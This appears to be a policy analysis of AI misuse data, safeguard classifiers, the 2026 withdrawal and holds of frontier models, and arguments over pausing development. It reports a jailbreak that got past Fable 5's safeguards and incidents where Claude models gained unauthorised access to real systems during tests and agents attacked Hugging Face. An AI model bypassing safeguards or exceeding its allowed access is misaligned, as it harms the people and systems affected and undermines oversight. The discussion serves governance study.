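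The 31% figure counts every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not anyone used AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* misreports it in its headline as the share of breaches in which AI helped hackers. The data come from 2025, before Mythos Preview and the models that followed it.

Verizon's figures on AI are based on work with Anthropic, which covered 793 malicious users, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who also wrote Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, gave Verizon some of the results. Like Anthropic's case reports, this sample covers only people Anthropic caught misusing Claude, so it can't show what share of all attackers use AI.

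In its 2026 report on data breaches, IBM found that attackers used AI in one breach in four, up 56% on the year before, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The average cost of a breach rose from $4.99 million to $6 million. IBM's count includes deepfake impersonation as well as AI-enabled malware, and an attacker can make a deepfake without a chatbot or a coding agent. The figure therefore overestimates the share of breaches that stricter controls on frontier language models could have affected.

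Britain's figures are more recent but less precise. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

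Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software, originally made for authorised testing, that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others left intruders with a foothold inside a network.

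The two November statements can both be true. AI-assisted attacks may have risen from a low base without much effect on the total, or attackers may have automated break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. The NCSC gave no count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

It did name two sources of the models behind these attacks: cheap, capable open models and illegal API resellers. Which is more common matters a great deal for containment. Attacks through resellers are failures of access controls, and providers could reduce them by finding and banning the resellers. But if most of the rise comes from open-weight models, neither access controls nor a halt to one company's hosted model would reduce it much.

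The timing is consistent with open-weight models being the cause, since Zhipu published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the agent software was spreading too, so the date alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These attacks are, for now, easy to detect. On that evidence, victims could prevent much of the present harm by patching their systems, without any change to the models. Harm is harder to prevent when a model finds flaws nobody has fixed, as Astra did in Irregular's tests.

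### Fraud losses

The FBI collects Americans' complaints about online crime, and its report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related ones separately. The totals below come from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the investment-scam figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Reports to the FBI for 2025 | AI-related | All | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
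| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |

Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26%, from 2024. Even if all AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. AI may make scams more effective, but the difference may also just reflect the kinds of scam involved. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses and tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

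The FBI identifies these cases from what victims write and the keywords they use, according to a statement it gave The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch. The FBI says the true number could be higher, and it probably is, because someone taken in by the Chinese studio's invented dating personas had no reason to mention AI unless they had seen through the deception. The count could also wrongly include scams that only mentioned AI, such as those promising profits from an "AI trading system" that didn't exist.

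Victims also cannot tell which model a scammer used, so nobody can divide the $893 million between hosted and open-weight models. Some of it may involve neither kind of language model, since a scammer can clone a relative's voice with a specialised program. The FBI's count is rough and probably too low, but it suggests that AI played a part in a small share of reported fraud in 2025. Only some of that fraud involved services whose owners could have banned the scammer.

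### Why neither a rise nor a plateau settles the matter

To judge whether access controls work, we would need to know how much harm there would have been in the same year without them. If AI-assisted crime rises, a critic will say that the controls have failed, and a defender will say that crime would otherwise have risen more.

| Invented figures | Harm in year 1 | Harm in year 2 | Year 2 without controls | Harm prevented in year 2 |
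|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises, controls work | 100 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| Harm rises, controls do nothing | 100 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Harm stays flat, controls work | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Harm stays flat, controls do nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Anyone who sees only the first two columns of harm can't tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Harm can rise despite effective controls because models improve, more criminals learn to use them, or open-weight models spread. If defenders have AI too, or criminals still earn enough with their old methods, harm can stay flat even when the controls are useless. The figures can also change when people start looking for AI's role. The FBI had no separate AI count before 2025, so part of any later increase may come from victims who have learned to mention AI.

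This problem is worse for biological weapons. We would expect the absence of an AI-assisted biological attack if the safeguards worked, but also if few people wanted to attack or if would-be attackers failed at the laboratory work, as most of the novices in the trial did. If attacks would happen once in 20 years without safeguards, any given year would still have about a 95% chance of passing without one.

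The same gap weakens arguments for a halt. Anyone who cites rising fraud as a reason to withdraw a model has to estimate how much of it would continue with other models, and that can't be estimated from the crime figures.

### Counts and comparisons that would help

Better incident reports would be a first step. Investigators could record whether they looked for signs of AI use, whether they found any, which model the attacker used, and whether the attacker got access through their own account, a stolen key or a reseller. The reports would also need a denominator: the number of incidents in which investigators had enough evidence to tell whether AI was used.

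Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 of 1,000 investigated breaches have enough evidence to tell whether AI played a part. It did in 100 of them, and the attackers used open-weight models in 70 of those and hosted models in 30. Perfect controls on hosted models could have affected at most 30 of the 400 breaches, or 7.5%, and fewer if some of those attackers would have switched to an open-weight model. Withdrawing every hosted model would have the same limit. If the split were reversed, either measure could have affected up to 70 breaches, or 17.5%.

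Where investigators can't identify the model, providers could fill some of the gaps by checking the details of an incident against their logs and reporting both matches and failures to match, though zero data retention would make those logs incomplete.

Comparing models with strong and weak safeguards would come closer to measuring the effect of the controls. A company could tighten its fraud classifier in some countries a few months before others, then compare how victims' reports changed in each. If reports fell by 30% where it tightened the classifier and by 10% elsewhere, the tighter classifier probably caused the extra fall. Victims' reports are a better measure than the company's own bans, because a better classifier catches more people and raises the number of bans even as harm falls. The company would also need other companies' data to see whether the scammers had moved to their services.

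Nobody should deliberately leave biological safeguards weak to run an experiment on the public. But a laboratory trial can use a harmless task in place of a dangerous one, as Hong and colleagues did when they compared people who had an unguarded model with people who had no model. A third group, using the same model with its safeguards on, would show how much of the uplift the safeguards remove. The researchers would have to set the classifiers to treat the harmless task as forbidden, or the safeguards would have nothing to block.

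Such a trial would have to be large. If about 7% of novices finish with the guarded model and about 14% with the unguarded one, each group would need roughly 320 people, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times the group size in Hong and colleagues' trial, although measuring partial progress could reduce the number needed.

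## Releases withdrawn or held back over safeguards in 2026

Trials comparing models with and without safeguards would take months, and in 2026 companies and the US government had to decide on releases without such trials. Three times, a developer withheld new models from most of the public while it or the government worked on safeguards. In a fourth case, the government forced a model off the market three days after its release.

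### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and AISI, had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

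Researchers at Amazon nonetheless found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government, and accounts of what happened next conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who thought Anthropic hadn't taken the request seriously enough. A source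 close to the company replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

On the afternoon of Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter that, according to S&P Global, required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts may be accurate if Lutnick named the users he feared but didn't explain what the bypass would let them do.

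The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American citizens. Anthropic asks only some users for identity documents, and even checking every user's might not have been enough, because an American driving licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters under that law to chip exporters about particular customers, but it had never before used such a letter to bar every foreigner from using a product. Members of Congress warned the department in a letter that the precedent could affect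 other developers, researchers and investors (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

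Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. The company doubts that any developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no company could release a new frontier model.

Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a second report in Fortune (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a better argument for their side. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so only the safeguards made Fable acceptable. If they were easy to bypass, Fable would carry much of the risk that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

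Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report described. She told Axios that the model had been helping in just the way defenders need (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Anthropic has the better case about what the researchers obtained. If Haiku can write the same demonstration, withdrawing Fable did not keep it from anyone. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the method might have produced. On 12 June, officials could not rule out that an attacker could extend the method to the sophisticated exploits that had made Mythos Preview so worrying. The earlier testing made this unlikely, but the Amazon researchers had just shown that the testing had missed at least one weakness.

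A short withdrawal to investigate can be reasonable when the worst case is bad enough. But running the same tasks on a few other models would probably have taken hours or days, and would have answered much of the question before hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, lost access.

The government may also have had other motives. In February it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security notes speculation that officials were targeting the company. This makes the directive weaker evidence that Fable's safeguards were bad, since officials might have responded more mildly to the same jailbreak at another company.

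### The return of both models

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. These organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Because there were so few users, the government could rely on knowing who they were and depend less on the filters.

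The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly refused more requests in ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already found the first version of Fable too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

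The classifier addressed one technique, and Anthropic did not claim that it did more. Even against that technique, if the classifier missed 1% of attempts, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws, so the fix probably changed little about what an attacker could learn about them from Claude. The fix is useful because it keeps people further from Fable's stronger abilities.

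Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government withdrew a well-protected model over a single weakness. CAISI's own account would help establish whether they were, but the Center for AI Safety says officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

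Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. It opened a programme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Some of these measures may protect the public more than the new classifier does, because they shorten the time it takes to fix any jailbreak once it is discovered.

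It is not known whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. On 12 June, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. In his letter, Lutnick expressed a fear about future use. Fortune relayed an unconfirmed report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. No known attack was under way for the withdrawal to stop, and the 19 days would probably have passed without a disaster even if Fable had stayed online.

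### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic had already held back a model voluntarily. Its employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public, largely because of these abilities.

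Anthropic's own rules did not require this decision. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, the company assessed that those risks remained low. According to a footnote in the model's documentation, the decision did not stem from the policy. The public was therefore relying on the judgement of Anthropic's managers, who could have decided otherwise without breaking the company's rules.

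Anthropic said release would depend on new safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its plan to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to try them first on an Opus model that posed less risk. Willison thought giving trusted security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 after concluding that its safeguards were good enough for a model of this class. It had kept building in the meantime, since the model behind Fable was an upgrade of Mythos Preview.

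OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In late June, while Fable was offline, two White House offices asked the company to release the model only to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

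The comparison with Mythos was only partly right. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But when OpenAI tested it on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack without producing a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

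About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI objected that this process keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else, but accepted it as the quickest route to a broad release.

That release came on 9 July, after further testing by CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes additional tests and meetings but no change to the safeguards. The 13-day delay seems to have given the government time to check controls that OpenAI had already built. The check had some value even if it changed nothing, because officials had until then relied mainly on OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

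A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed anyone's permission, and pointed out that a presidential order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But the government had just forced a competitor's product off the market, so its request to OpenAI was only partly voluntary. One person familiar with the Anthropic directive called it a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now risk defying the White House. The request to OpenAI also counts somewhat against the theory that the government was singling out Anthropic.

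### The hold of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. He wrote that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause.

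Of the four cases, this one bears most directly on whether access controls can substitute for a halt. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to sell its newest models, but it examined its own classifiers and concluded that they were not good enough. It had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, which made a late launch more visible than it would have been before. A reputation for caution may benefit the company, but probably not enough to make up for the lost sales.

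Outsiders have little to check the hold against. In the passage about it, Amodei gives no date and no test that the classifiers must pass, so Anthropic might be waiting for a large improvement or a small one. The decision also concerns models not yet on sale, so it leaves open whether the classifiers on current models are as strong as they should be. Anthropic evidently thinks they are, since its standard rises with a model's capability.

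### Halts that end when the controls improve

| Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Who decided | Way back to general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only | From 7 April | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, first used on this class of model with Fable 5 on 9 June |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | 12 June to 1 July | Commerce Department, then Anthropic for all users | A new classifier and closer work with the government |
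| GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies only | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Government tests |
| New Anthropic models held back | Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Better misuse classifiers |

Each halt compensated for controls that someone thought were too weak or too little tested, and ending it depended on better or better-tested controls. Neither the companies nor the government treated halts and controls as rival policies. None of the four restrictions required the developer to stop training stronger models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra within three months of GPT-5.6.

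This is close to what the safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes, which is that a developer has a month to repair a broken safeguard and must otherwise restrict the model. Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguard in 18 days, but the model was already offline, on the government's orders and against Anthropic's judgement. No developer in these cases chose to withdraw a model that was already on sale. Holding back an unreleased model costs a company expected revenue, while withdrawing a released one also takes away a product that customers have started to depend on. The episodes are good evidence that developers will sometimes delay a release, but much weaker evidence that they would voluntarily withdraw a profitable model if a safeguard failed badly.

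Partial access reduced the drawbacks of the halts. While the public waited, Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, and about 150 more organisations were due to join them by June. Only the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off defenders as well as attackers, and the first group of defenders to regain Mythos 5 did so after two weeks. A developer that already knows its most trustworthy users can stop a general release and still keep much of the defensive benefit.

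### The training pauses had other reasons

Both companies also paused some training in 2026, for reasons other than customer misuse. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and on 4 August AISI reported another from its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed.

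Stronger misuse classifiers would not have prevented these incidents, because Anthropic and AISI had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and no customer was trying to cause harm. The remedies instead included better isolation of the test systems and a detector that stops a model when it tries to break out of them.

A weakness of both these pauses and the release holds is that each company decides for itself when it has done enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that companies should take whatever time they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Nothing guarantees that they will, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent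 hacks*. He wants predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

In November, Amodei disclosed a training delay in the same essay as the release hold. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Some coverage wrongly applied the six weeks to the release hold, which has no announced length. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and he continues to oppose a general pause, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

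Weight security matters for misuse because every access control on a hosted model depends on the weights staying secure. Someone who stole them could run the model as if it were open-weight. If a developer can't yet protect the weights of a much stronger model from a foreign intelligence service, better classifiers won't help against that service, but delaying the model until the security is ready might.

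## The dispute over whether misuse justifies stopping development

In 2026, companies and officials used halts as a stopgap while they repaired or tested safeguards. Some people want developers to stop for much longer, and cite misuse as one reason. Arguments about this often treat three claims as one: that access controls are imperfect, that misuse does serious harm, and that stopping would reduce the harm. Someone can accept the first two and still doubt the third, since released models stay in use during a training pause. Stopping has the clearest effect on abilities that no available model has yet.

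### The case that access controls are enough

On misuse, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to this view. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

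Amodei sells the models, so a concession from one of his critics counts for more than his own claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he accepts that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

The case reports partly support this view. Most known misuse consists of familiar crimes committed with less effort, and Britain's cybersecurity agency thought basic security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The best reply is that this record covers only models that criminals have already used. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence, and that biological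 risks might soon follow. The record is a good reason to keep today's models on sale, but it can't show that the same safeguards will be enough for a model with abilities no criminal has had before.

Defenders also need strong models. This is a good argument against withdrawing a model from everyone, but a weaker one against holding back its general release, because a developer can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The argument is also stronger for hacking than for biology, because one company's patch can protect every user of a program, whereas Amodei notes that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

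By delaying cures, a halt would also harm people who had no part in the misuse. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, a stop of several years would lead to a great many deaths.

Supporters of holds reply that most proposed holds are far shorter than an indefinite stop. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation. Waiting six more weeks for the AI model that helps discover it would add less than 2% to that time. Harm to honest users is therefore a strong argument against an indefinite stop, but not against a delay of weeks to fix a known weakness.

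### Holding models back until they meet a standard

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under the legislative proposal that Anthropic published with his June essay, a qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if it found the risks unacceptable. Misuse is central to the first two, so in Amodei's view it can justify blocking a release.

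By November he wanted the government to be able to block training as well. According to Johnson, Amodei is also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he is more enthusiastic about pauses that end when safeguards improve, because they reward safer technology. A developer with better classifiers could resume sooner under such a pause, whereas a flat limit would slow it as much as a developer with none.

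Someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown can help whichever company is ahead, and when Amodei first called for one, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

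Amodei proposes giving the decision to the government or to private evaluators it authorises. Anthropic has also brought in outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, and given them much the same access as employees. These evaluators could let the public check a company's claims about whether its classifiers still need work.

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that government control has its own dangers. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The limit alone would not have prevented that dispute, because the government's stated concern was hacking, which is one of the four. A rule requiring officials to publish their evidence, or to test whether weaker models could do the same thing, would have helped more.

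The standard is also hard to write down in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe but does not specify the tests they must pass, because the company thinks it is too early to say which tests will matter. Amodei says that a fixed list can leave companies spending 95% of their compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little. But a company that faces a legal ban needs to know what would lift it. A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe is a possible compromise. The law would set the acceptable level of risk, and each developer would have to show how its safeguards meet it.

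Only Congress could make such a standard binding across the United States. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, which they did in November.

Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that liability is enough on its own. The threat of damages might push a company to fix a weakness that fraudsters exploit, but no company could pay for the harm if someone misused its model to cause a pandemic.

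### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to hold itself to such a standard. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

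On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer makes this promise. It argued that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

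The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
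| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row shows the situation Anthropic feared when it made the change. A promise to stop would harm the company most in that situation.

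Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

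Williams and Freund nonetheless ended up more favourable to dropping the promise than they began. The promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest account of what Anthropic will do than a promise it would not keep. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, although it still mostly grades its own work.

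Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises can be trusted.

The new policy keeps a minimum standard for safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with vetting for exempted users, bug bounties and threat intelligence. But the standard is the same as in 2025, when four members of the public got past a version of those classifiers in about a week. Safeguards that were good enough for that year's models may not be enough for much stronger ones.

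There is no such minimum for hacking. The old policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and Williams and Freund note that the new one removed them. In June, Amodei put cybersecurity first among the risks for which the government should be able to block a release, a condition that his own company's main safety policy did not contain.

Anthropic's conduct since February has been better than its critics feared. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it has since held back models twice, though no rule required it to. But neither case tested whether the company would keep a promise it would rather break, which is when a promise matters most.

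### How far calls to stop rest on misuse

People who want a general stop often mention misuse, but they put more weight on AI that escapes human control. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, propose a worldwide cap on training compute. The dangers they list include disinformation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, followed by economic disruption and permanent loss of human control, but they describe the cap's purpose as preventing "uncontrollably powerful AI". Most of their enforcement mechanisms come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation best known for warning that humans could not control a superintelligent AI.

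The cap also suits loss of control better than misuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of. That is a serious problem if the fear is a new kind of mind, but the worst kinds of misuse are easier to name in advance. Testers can check whether a model builds working exploits or helps with a known pathogen. A pause triggered by such tests would leave harmless models alone, while a cap would stop large models whether or not they helped criminals.

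A cap also does less to prevent misuse as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this and propose that experts keep lowering the cap. But even a lower cap might not cover post-training like that used for GLM-5.3.

The recent protests also focus mainly on loss of control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

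The same is true of Amodei's milder call to slow down. In September he mentioned cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but said he had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Neither involved a malicious customer. He still regards a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Better access controls would therefore not address the main concern of most people who want to stop development, and a rise in fraud or hacking adds little to their main argument. Misuse alone could still justify a stop if a coming model would let many people obtain a catastrophic weapon and no safeguard could reliably prevent it. Amodei allows for this possibility. He expects that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, giving severe biological risk as an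 example, and would then consider stricter measures than he now proposes.

A stop on those grounds would have to come before anyone trained the model, and cover every developer able to train it. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and that some of the technology it would need is also missing.

### Whether a halt hands the lead to careless developers

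Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is about who leads the industry. Misuse raises a narrower question, which is where the malicious users go.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has 1,000 malicious users and its safeguards let 2% of them, or 20 people, succeed. A rival's equally capable model lets 20% succeed. If the careful developer withdraws its model and 300 of the 1,000 switch to the rival, 60 succeed there, three times as many as before. The withdrawal reduces misuse only if fewer than 100 switch. In general, misuse stays the same when the share of malicious users who switch equals the careful developer's misuse success rate divided by the rival's. The better a company's safeguards are, the fewer users need to switch for its withdrawal to increase misuse.

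The argument that halting would send malicious users to a rival is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, since each successful misuse would do less harm. It is also weaker against a pause in training, because the careful developer's current model would stay on sale and malicious users would switch only as rivals released something better.

Fears about rival countries concern military power more than crime. Amodei thinks a nation three years behind in powerful AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War Marines, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop it first. But he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

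These positions are compatible if the precautions take less time than the length of the American lead. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, trail by about three to seven months, so the United States could probably keep its lead through a unilateral delay of weeks, and perhaps of a few months, but not through an open-ended stop. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrain China. The first two concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. If such measures slowed Chinese developers, American companies could pause for longer without losing the lead, but the measures would not reduce misuse of American models.

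Caution may hurt companies commercially less than they fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced its training delay. Investors may have been reacting to other news, and a six-week delay provides only limited evidence. Johnson thinks Anthropic meant the delay to encourage competitors towards a larger halt, but Amodei also suggested that the company would not hold back while competitors overtook it.

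### Whether failures become costly faster than safeguards improve

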